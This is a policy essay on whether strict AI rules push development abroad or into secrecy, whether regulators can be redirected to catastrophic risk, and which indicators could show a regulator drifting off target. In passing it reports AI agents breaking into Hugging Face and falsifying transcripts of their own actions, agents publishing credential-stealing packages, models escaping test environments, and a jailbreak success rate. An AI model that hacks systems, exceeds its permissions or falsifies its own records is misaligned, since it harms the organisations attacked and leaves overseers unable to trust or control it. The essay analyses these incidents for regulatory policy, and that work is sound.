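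Four of the five products reached Europe after delays of roughly three to 18 months. Companies or regulators cited two laws, the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after every launch in the table. Some delays had more than one cause. Apple, for example, also needed time to add European languages. The table leaves out the many products that launched in Europe on time, so it doesn't show how common delays are.

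These delays put European users at some disadvantage, but they are poor evidence that strict rules move development elsewhere, because the companies developed most of this AI in the United States before, during and after the delays.

### What carbon leakage suggests

Economists have for decades studied a similar problem with carbon taxes: if one country taxes carbon, factories elsewhere may produce more and emit more. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and other countries emit 14 more, leakage is 14% and global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes. The tax raises global emissions only if leakage exceeds 100%.

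In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of 25 studies, most of them based on economic models. Typical estimates of carbon leakage ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. With border adjustments, which usually charge importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6%. Studies of actual trade have had mixed results. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more carbon in goods from countries without such targets. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing, but the EU had given exposed industries many free permits, so the policy was not very strict.

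Leakage can do serious local harm even when the average is lower. The United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, and exports of used batteries to Mexico for recycling rose. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that the health of babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants got worse compared with that of babies born slightly farther away. In the earlier formula, k was probably well above 1 for those families.

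AI development could leak abroad more than carbon emissions do. A company can send a finished model across a border in minutes, whereas cement is expensive to ship. A few companies also do most frontier development, so a single departure could move a large share of it. Leakage could also occur through the chip market, without any company moving. In many climate models, when one country burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if a training limit led American companies to buy fewer AI chips, foreign developers might buy them at a lower price, unless export controls stopped them.

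Strict civilian AI rules may push less activity elsewhere than carbon prices do. Carbon prices can take a large share of a cement maker's profits, but a frontier developer's compliance costs are small compared with its spending on chips and staff. Rules based on market access, like those in the AI Act, also apply to foreign sellers, much as carbon border adjustments do. But they don't prevent development from moving to a military program that sells nothing, and the carbon estimates are of little help in predicting whether it would.

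### Evidence that would decide between the routes

Of the three routes, concealment inside companies has the strongest evidence. Developers already use powerful models before release, the law often regulates that period lightly, and developers can avoid duties this way without a new site or customer. It is still unknown whether regulation makes the period longer. Developers could help answer this by telling regulators when staff first used each model and when it was released. If the gap between those dates grew after the European Commission's power to fine began in August 2026, and grew most for models sold in Europe, regulation would be a likely cause. Safety testing could also lengthen the gap, so regulators would need to know what staff used the models for before release.

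To measure displacement to military programs, analysts would need the share of frontier training that defence budgets pay for and the number of researchers who leave civilian laboratories for classified work. They would have to compare countries that face similar threats but have different civilian AI rules, since war increases military spending regardless of those rules. To measure relocation, they would need the location of large training runs before and after a law, along with electricity prices, subsidies and chip supplies at each site. Cloud companies and chip makers already hold much of that information, but governments would have to collect it before a strict law took effect to have a baseline.

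## Whether regulators built for one purpose can be turned to catastrophic risk

Suppose a country spends five years building an AI regulator to police hiring software and copyright, and then decides that catastrophic risk matters more. Much of that work is still useful if the country can redirect the regulator, but most of it is wasted if the only option is to shut the regulator down.

Optimists expect that an existing regulator would need few new tools to address catastrophic risk. Its inspectors could demand documents under the powers they already have, and the companies that report to it already know whom to call. Pessimists think an agency becomes specialized in its first task. It writes procedures for that task and hires people who are good at it, and the businesses that make money from those procedures want to keep them.

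### How institutions change their purpose

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe how institutions change without anyone abolishing them.

- In conversion, people turn existing rules to a new purpose. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Clean Air Act of 1970, which Congress wrote mainly against smog and soot, to regulate greenhouse gases.
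- In layering, legislators add new rules on top of old ones. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the EU added a chapter on general-purpose models to a draft AI Act that had covered only systems with a defined use.
- In drift, the rules stay the same while the world changes around them. The American federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, so inflation has steadily reduced its value.

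Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where the rules leave officials a lot of discretion and defenders of the old purpose can't block the change. If the defenders are strong and the rules are tight, reformers usually have to settle for adding new rules alongside the old ones. Discretion also makes a conversion easier to undo. For example, in February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding on which its greenhouse gas rules depended.

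Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains why an institution's old purpose often persists. Path dependence means that each step along a path makes it harder to leave. American Social Security, for example, pays today's pensions out of today's wages, so a switch to personal savings accounts would make one generation pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own.

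Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* raises a similar worry about the EU. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and the paper expects it to be difficult to amend and warns that it could commit institutions to a path that AI does not follow. The Act has been easier to amend than the paper expected. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they took effect eight months later. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they added prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools as well as the well-known delays. But many companies wanted the delays, and hardly anyone defended the apps that the new prohibitions target. It would be harder to amend a rule that a powerful industry wants to keep.

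### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States each redirected a government AI institute in 2025. Both institutes employ the kind of expert a regulator of catastrophic risk would need, though neither is a regulator.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, kept its research teams, and continued hiring, reporting more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its published work changed relatively little. That year it released tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also continued to study political persuasion.

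The American institute changed more. Its first director left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. But it must also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies.

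CAISI's best-known work in 2025 was an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. CAISI continued to examine American products too, and that year it helped OpenAI find security flaws in ChatGPT's agent.

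These cases fit Mahoney and Thelen's account of conversion. No detailed statute fixed either institute's duties, so a minister could change them with an announcement, and a later one could change them back. The institutes kept their technical skills because the new aims still required them. Both had tested dangerous capabilities from the start, so their experience does not show that a team hired to audit recruitment software could learn to test for biological weapons.

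### What the attack on Hugging Face tested

According to The Next Web, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. LawAI reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that some falsified the transcripts of their own actions. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, were also involved.

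The attack tested whether officials could use the EU's product-based AI law when a company's own experiment went wrong.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on models. LawAI finds that serious harm to property is the only listed harm that could plausibly apply to the attack, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack.

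The Commission had tried to close this gap before the attack. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and give the example of a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. The code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, but neither document binds a court. LawAI still supports this broader reading, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision in light of its purpose. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, legislators layered a chapter on models onto a product law, and officials are now trying to convert the product law's definition to serve that chapter.

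The internal model was a second obstacle, because the Act may not cover a model that never reaches the market. LawAI thinks the Act probably did apply to the attack because a commercial model, Sol, was also involved. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and a useful report about Sol would have had to describe the internal model too. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Their case would have been much stronger if the internal model had acted alone.

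OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded the public software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A regulator that hears only about the most famous incident will have a poor idea of how often such incidents happen.

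California's SB 53 was aimed at catastrophic risk from the start, but its reporting rules don't fit the attack any better. Three of its four categories of critical incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a developer can hardly judge with confidence. A report has to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. LawAI recommends defining incidents by observable events, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's governor has ordered officials to propose changes.

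### What the Commission did with its new powers

OpenAI already had reporting duties when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the European Commission could not yet enforce them. Its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The Financial Express reports that OpenAI briefed the Commission voluntarily before August, as did Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests.

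The Commission used its powers within four weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests the Commission sent in late August. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about transparency and copyright. The optimists can point to these requests because officials used the same legal power for two very different aims and needed no new law.

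In October, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked a full picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press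 and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

A company cannot report an attack it has not noticed, which limits what any reporting duty can achieve. LawAI therefore wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents.

The Commission responded quickly for a new enforcer, but slowly given the danger. Nearly four months passed between the attack and its detailed questions in November. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that a formal investigation could follow. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it recalled (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026), but by late November it was still gathering information. The AI Office's attention seems to be broadening. At a meeting with outside advisers on 16 November, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research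 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### What carries over to a new risk

Legal powers carry over well because they apply to a company rather than a particular hazard. Officials who can inspect a developer's copyright records can use the same authority to ask how it contains its agents. But each power is limited by its legal purpose. The Commission can demand what it needs to check compliance with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It could not use the same article to require a list of chips from a data centre owner that develops no models.

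Security clearances carry over too, since vetting shows that someone can keep secrets on any subject. Access to a model that is good at hacking is a security risk. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to such a model in May 2026, a spokesman could not yet say which EU body would receive it and gave no details of how officials would protect it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

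Specialist knowledge is much harder to redirect. An expert on copyright can't easily judge whether a test environment will contain an AI agent that tries to escape. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff in 2026, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. By May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The EU was about to gain the power to compel companies to cooperate, which Britain lacked, but it had far fewer testers.

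The EU has begun to fill this gap with outside experts and new facilities. In June it appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It is also building its own secure test environments. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the commissioner said the EU planned to expand its testing capacity, especially for cybersecurity, and aimed to have the expanded capacity working by 2027. Even if the plan succeeds, that capacity will arrive months after the legal powers take effect.

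Technical standards transfer least well to catastrophic risk. New York's impact ratio, for example, doesn't measure whether an AI agent can escape. Someone has to write a new standard for that, and late standards have already helped delay the EU's high-risk rules.

Trust is harder to assess. Aviation regulators get honest reports partly because they promise not to punish many of the mistakes people admit. LawAI suggests that the AI Office offer developers similar protection, but developers might doubt such a promise from a regulator known for large fines over paperwork. People who see an AI agency as a political censor might also ignore its warnings about a dangerous model. Both concerns are plausible, but there is little evidence from AI regulators either way.

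A regulator's older tasks rarely disappear. On 2 December 2026, the AI Office became one of the enforcers of an EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or go to court. Victims who complain will expect an answer, while nobody files a complaint about a catastrophe that has not happened. Unless the office grows, each new task leaves it less time for rare dangers.

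### How long older regulators took

In July 2024, the ADVANCE Act required America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors more efficiently and to add this goal to its mission statement within a year. The NRC adopted the new statement in January 2025. Its practice changed too, and in December 2025 it finished its safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, well ahead of the original schedule. The Act wasn't the only cause, since a presidential order in May 2025 had also required faster decisions. The NRC's engineers were still checking reactor designs, as they always had.

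The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a closer precedent for a regulator responding to a danger that changed. It already had rules against sabotage, but after 11 September 2001 it had to prepare for much stronger attackers. It issued its first emergency orders to power plants in February 2002 and opened a new security office that April. A year later it ordered plants to prepare for larger attacks, but it did not complete the permanent rule until March 2007.

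The FDA moved faster in 2020, using a power to authorise medicines in an emergency that Congress had given it in 2004, mainly with bioterrorism in mind. The health secretary activated this power for the coronavirus in February, and in March the FDA began moving reviewers onto treatments for it. The FDA authorised the first vaccine in December, three weeks after Pfizer applied. Speed also led to a mistake. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in March and withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work against the coronavirus.

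Another change at the FDA took decades. In 1962, Congress told the agency to check whether the drugs it had approved as safe since 1938 also worked. Manufacturers defended products they were already selling, and the FDA had still not finished in 1984.

| Change | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC adopts a new mission statement | July 2024 | January 2025 | 6 months |
| FDA authorises a coronavirus vaccine | February 2020 | December 2020 | 10 months |
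| EU bans AI that makes nonconsensual sexual images | January 2026, when the Commission began investigating X's Grok | December 2026 | 11 months |
| EU can fine developers of general-purpose models | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| NRC completes its rule on stronger attacks | September 2001 | March 2007 | 5 years 6 months |
| FDA reviews whether older drugs work | October 1962 | Unfinished in 1984 | More than 20 years |

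These cases were hand-picked and are not a fair sample, and their starting points are partly a matter of judgement. Still, the FDA acted quickly in 2020 because it already had the legal power, employed people who knew how to evaluate a vaccine, and faced companies that wanted a decision. A regulator that turned to catastrophic AI risk would probably have, at most, the legal power.

### Whether governments are running out of time

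Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to use that ability.

1. Governments may one day conclude that further frontier development is too dangerous.
2. To stop it, they would have to ban training above a compute threshold, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and let rival countries verify all of this.
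3. Events could make such a system much more expensive, or impossible.
4. Some of these events are irreversible, and nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.
5. Governments should therefore act early to keep the option open.

The second step is narrower than the title suggests. Barnett acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments that would accept less assurance, for instance by relying on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports. Governments might lose the option of a halt that every major power could verify, but they could still redirect a regulator after that. However, today's AI regulators have little of what such a halt would require. The Commission asks companies how they secure and monitor their models, while a halt would also depend on knowing where the chips are. Officials who enforce export controls are closer to having that information.

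Barnett lists 15 ways of losing the option and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Judgement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Falling compute requirements; the release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

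His case is strongest for models whose parameters anyone can download. The largest of these take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could collect every copy. His case is weaker for a dangerous model that its developer keeps secure. He rates even the creation of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. Even if he is right, a government could still monitor how the developer used the model, as he recommends. The ratings are also one researcher's judgements, and he attaches no dates to them.

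The political obstacles look more reversible, as he says. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other.

The attack on Hugging Face also supports his warning that a company could train a dangerous model without officials knowing it existed, because the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had not planned to release. He proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles. As a further option, he suggests permanent inspectors at AI companies, modelled on the NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants.

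The last step depends on early action having few drawbacks. Barnett describes them as relatively small, which is probably right for reporting duties. But he would also fit new chips with location trackers that nobody could switch off, and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Those measures affect ordinary users, help the largest companies and give governments a new means of surveillance. The lack of a visible deadline doesn't settle whether the measures are worthwhile, because the option to act later might survive for decades without them. His better argument is that a government can repeal an unneeded tracking rule but can't easily recover chips that have scattered around the world.

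An unknown deadline also changes how attractive a misaimed regulator looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new agency would take four years to become useful. Redirecting an old one would take one year if nobody resisted and six years if somebody did. If the chance of no resistance is 30%, redirecting the old agency takes on average

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5 years.

A government with plenty of time should build a new agency. But if the chance to act lasts only three years, a new agency is never ready in time, while an existing regulator given the job is ready in three cases out of ten. A government could try both, but they would compete for the same few experts.

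Legislators could improve those odds by writing emergency powers in advance, as Congress did for the FDA 16 years before the pandemic. They would need a narrow trigger and an expiry date, like other powers that a government might turn against its critics. They would also be of little use without a permanent team that already knew how to test the models.

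## Signs that strong regulation is drifting off target

A government that can redirect its AI regulator still has to notice when it should. Military and flood-defence planners face a similar problem, because they commit money to a plan years ahead and want early warning if the reasons for it no longer apply. Their methods suit AI regulation fairly well, although many of the necessary figures are scattered or secret.

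### What makes a good signpost

RAND, an American research institute, developed one such method for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) advises planners to list the assumptions a plan depends on and work out which could fail. Planners then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure. They also define shaping actions to protect an assumption and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

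A later book, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the method with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Booking the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case yours breaks down is a hedging action. An AI law that relies on audits assumes auditors report faults honestly. Assigning auditors at random would help protect that assumption, and hiring inspectors who can test products themselves would prepare for its failure.

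Good signposts are hard to find. The Army's planners assumed that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would count against the assumption, but Dewar and colleagues thought even several such cases would be ambiguous. Planners have to judge how many cases, for and against, would amount to a clear sign. They should also prefer signposts that are hard to fake.

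Dutch flood planners use a method called adaptive policy pathways, in which they map several sequences of measures and switch between them as conditions change. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, give each signpost a "signal value", the reading at which planners should act. That value has to leave enough time to prepare and build the next measure.

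The earliest signs are often not the most persuasive. Global sea level gives an earlier signal than measurements on the Dutch coast, because the global average fluctuates less. The number of times a storm barrier has to close gives a later signal, but one that is more meaningful to the people who run the barrier. In AI, a fall in the compute needed for a dangerous ability is an early sign, and a break-in by a model trained with little compute is a late but convincing one. For catastrophes, regulators would have to rely on near misses.

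A sign that regulation is misdirected should appear early enough for officials to act and be hard for the regulator or industry to manipulate. It should also point to one mechanism, such as regulatory capture or compliance theatre, so that officials know what to fix. Officials should publish the value that would count as a warning before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone can pick a value that suits them.

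An AI regulator would have to state which risks it considers most important before anyone could show that it had drifted away from them. Dutch flood regulation is easier to judge because the Dutch already agree that it should prevent floods.

### Nine indicators

In the table, "not checked" means that figures may exist.

| Measure | Failure it would reveal | Latest value | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
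| Share of enforcement actions by type of harm | Officials pursue easy cases instead of serious ones | EU data protection law: 849 fines for having no adequate legal basis, out of roughly 2,700 | That breach is the most common |
| Share of audits that lead a company to change or withdraw a product | Compliance theatre | New York's hiring law does not make employers report changes | The products were already sound |
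| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Compliance theatre | The audited company, in New York and, from 2028, in Illinois | Auditors fear for their reputation |
| Time from a serious incident to a changed rule | Officials cannot change the regulator's aim | 11 months, for the EU's ban on AI that makes nonconsensual sexual images | Officials need time to gather evidence |
| Age of technical thresholds | A proxy no longer tracks danger | The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP has not changed since August 2024 | Officials reviewed the number and it still fits |
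| Approval time for beneficial uses | Precautionary freeze | Not checked | Companies send incomplete applications |
| Share of frontier training under a military or security exemption | Displacement | Not checked | A war has raised military demand |
| Share of senior staff who move between regulator and industry | Regulatory capture | Not checked | Few people elsewhere have the skills |
| Share of content orders that concern politics | Political control | Not checked | An election has brought a wave of fake videos |

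The earliest of these signs is a bill that has companies pay their own auditors, since anyone can see this before the law takes effect. But it shows only that auditors have a reason to be lenient. Records of whether audits change products are much better evidence, though they take years to collect.

Several of the measures are easy to manipulate. An agency can shorten its approval times by counting only the time after an application is complete, and it can respond quickly to an incident by changing a trivial rule.

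Watching many indicators also produces false alarms. Suppose that each of the nine has a 10% chance of giving one in any year, and that they are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

Waiting for two alarms in the same year cuts the chance to about 23%, but it would also miss some real drift. A sensible compromise is to investigate after one alarm and change the rules only after more evidence. The Dutch government's flood programme did something similar when signs emerged that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed. It commissioned more research and did not change the timing of its plan.

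### First worked indicator: the age of the EU's compute threshold

One indicator is the time since the EU last changed its training-compute threshold for general-purpose models. Only a change with published reasons should count, so that one made only for show doesn't restart the count.

An old compute threshold can be a sign of drift, because training becomes more efficient over time. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes only about 10²⁵ after 25 months, which is low enough to slip under a 10²⁵ threshold. About 25 months therefore seems a reasonable limit on how long a threshold should go without review.

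The time needed to change a threshold also matters. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a new threshold, and can extend that by another three. If drafting and consultation took nine months, an unopposed change would take about a year, so the Commission would have to start work 13 months after the previous change.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission therefore needed to start by September 2025, and the threshold reached its age limit in September 2026. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to any change. By this measure the Act shows a sign of drifting off target, and the Commission should publish its reasons for keeping or changing the threshold.

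But anyone who picks 25 months now already knows how old the threshold is, so this is a demonstration and not a fair test. The result also depends on the efficiency estimate, and a faster rate would have triggered the warning much sooner. The threshold's age also doesn't show whether the Commission should raise or lower it.

### Second worked indicator: what European privacy fines punish

AI law has produced too few penalties to sort by type of harm. The GDPR has produced thousands, so it gives a better idea of how the first indicator in the table would work. The measure is the share of fines, by number and by value, for each type of breach. It would be a reasonable signal of drift if that share fell two years in a row for the breaches the regulator had named as most serious.

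The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines. By March 2026, it had recorded 2,685 fines worth about €6.11 billion in total (CMS, *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary*, 2026). The most common breach is using personal data without an adequate legal basis, such as valid consent. Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead* reports 849 fines for it, worth €2.99 billion. This breach is one of CMS's nine categories, so both counts probably come from the same database. If so, it accounts for about 32% of the fines and 49% of their total value.

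Whether a company may use someone's data at all is a central question in privacy law, so these figures don't suggest that regulators mostly punish paperwork. They can't rule out drift either, because the signal requires three years of figures and these are a single cumulative total. The category is also broad enough that it could include both a company that tracks millions of people and a shop with a badly placed camera.

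Enforcement practices also differ by country, which makes the fines harder to interpret. Sweden's regulator tends to warn companies before it fines them. Spain has issued 1,060 fines, nearly 40% of the total if the counts match, and CMS notes that its average fine is much lower than in most other countries. A change in Spanish practice could therefore look like a change in Europe's priorities.

### How rising fines can mislead

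More fines and higher total penalties do not necessarily mean that enforcement is getting tougher. CMS's 2026 report recorded 440 more fines than its 2025 report and €487.6 million more in penalties, but the added fines average about €1.1 million, compared with about €2.5 million for the earlier ones. The earlier average is still about €2.0 million without the largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta.

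Smaller fines could mean that regulators have turned to easier targets, or that they have begun to protect people from smaller companies they used to ignore. The increase in value may also be a net figure if courts have reduced some of the older fines. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, publishes its enforcement figures every October and has often announced a record. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) examined the enforcement actions behind these figures. It covered 9,679 actions over 15 years, according to The Intercept (2015).

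Two practices had raised the SEC's count of enforcement actions. The SEC might take a company to court, then bring several more actions to bar individuals from the industry for the same misconduct, and count each one separately. It had also brought more cases against companies that filed their financial reports late. These cases are easy to win because, as Lynch (2015) explains, the SEC does not have to show that the company meant to break the law.

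Some invented numbers show the effect.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of serious misconduct | 300 | 300 |
| Follow-up actions from the same cases | 100 | 140 |
| Late reports | 100 | 160 |
| Total that the agency announces | 500 | 600 |

An agency can announce a 20% increase in enforcement cases even though it has taken on no more serious ones and their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 50%. *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (Insurance Journal, 2015) reports that a study by Velikonja found the SEC's core enforcement had stayed level since 2002. The SEC's head of enforcement disputed several of her observations, and the agency says it is open about how it counts. Companies that file reports late also do some harm, since investors depend on those reports. Still, the rising totals were poor evidence that the SEC was catching more serious fraud.

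An AI regulator could develop the same habit. An official can see from a company's website that it hasn't published a summary of its training data, but showing that a developer failed to contain its agents takes experts months of work. If the European Commission starts announcing its annual number of AI cases, it should report the two kinds separately.

### Who could collect the figures

An agency already holds most of the records of its own cases, but it has reasons to present them favourably. Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee found that the SEC files twice as many cases in September as in other months, according to Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*. They also linked the extra cases to smaller fines. September is the last month before the agency reports its year's results to Congress and justifies its next budget. An agency that wins funding by reporting high totals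 has little reason to publish a figure that makes those totals look less impressive.

Outside auditors can check a regulator's figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Securities and Exchange Commission* found that the SEC had written procedures for recording enforcement data but none for the statistics it published, and the SEC agreed to write some. A body like the GAO could also read a random sample of an AI regulator's case files and classify each by the harm involved. Those classifications would be harder to manipulate than the agency's own labels.

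Private groups can fill some of the gaps, as CMS does for privacy fines. But CMS warns that countries differ in what they publish, and that the true number of cases is probably much higher. Outsiders would have even more trouble tracking military exemptions, because governments classify the contracts. A government that used AI law against its critics would be very unlikely to publish a count of its political orders. AI companies could publish the orders instead, as the Oversight Board recommends, unless the law forbade it.

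Ministers may also dislike signal values because they take away discretion. A government that has promised to review a threshold after 25 months has to explain itself if it misses the deadline. Reluctance is not always self-interested, though. When the Dutch flood programme set up a group of ten experts to watch for signals, some of the people involved saw little need for it because the programme already reviewed its plans every six years. That may often be enough for sea level, but AI changes much faster.

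It would be easiest to write these duties into a law before the regulator exists, when no official yet has a record to defend.

### Whether existing tools measure aim and capacity

Two tools from 2026 could help, although neither measures both aim and capacity. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores the text of an AI policy on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. It divides these goals into 31 weighted topics. Under safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

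The software cuts a policy into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model turns each passage and each topic's definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then measures how close each passage's list is to each topic's list and keeps the best match for each topic. The EU's AI Act scores about 61 out of 100 for safety and security and 53 for national security.

These scores measure which subjects a text discusses, not whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something, so a clause that excludes military AI from a law could raise the law's national security score. The tool also separates some goals poorly. The 20 policies the team picked as models of safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues see this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since both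 goals involve protection against cyberattacks. Even so, the overlap would make a gradual shift from one goal to the other hard to detect.

The tool measures part of a law's stated aim but doesn't measure capacity. One expert the team interviewed suggested scoring enforcement under every goal, but even that would cover only what is written in the law.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* starts from possible crises to work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. A full assessment would compare 65 capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use, with 28 scenarios. The team has so far rated 13 capabilities, each at most twice, using its own judgement. In some scenarios involving loss of control, 12 of the 13 were rated indispensable.

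The method produces a list of needs. It assumes a generally competent government and postpones auditing what any real government can do. It also doesn't specify what values would count as warning signs. But it can reveal that regulation has the wrong target if planners choose their scenarios carefully. In the mid-2000s, the United States based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list still reflected them long after the threats had changed.

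An auditor could compare how a regulator's staff spend their time with the two tools' findings on what the law's text emphasises and what a crisis would require. This would also take the regulator's timesheets, which neither tool collects. Suppose the law emphasises loss of control and the planning exercise shows a need for people who can contain a runaway model, but staff spend 90% of their hours on missing training-data summaries. The timesheets would then make clear that the regulator is mainly focused on those summaries.
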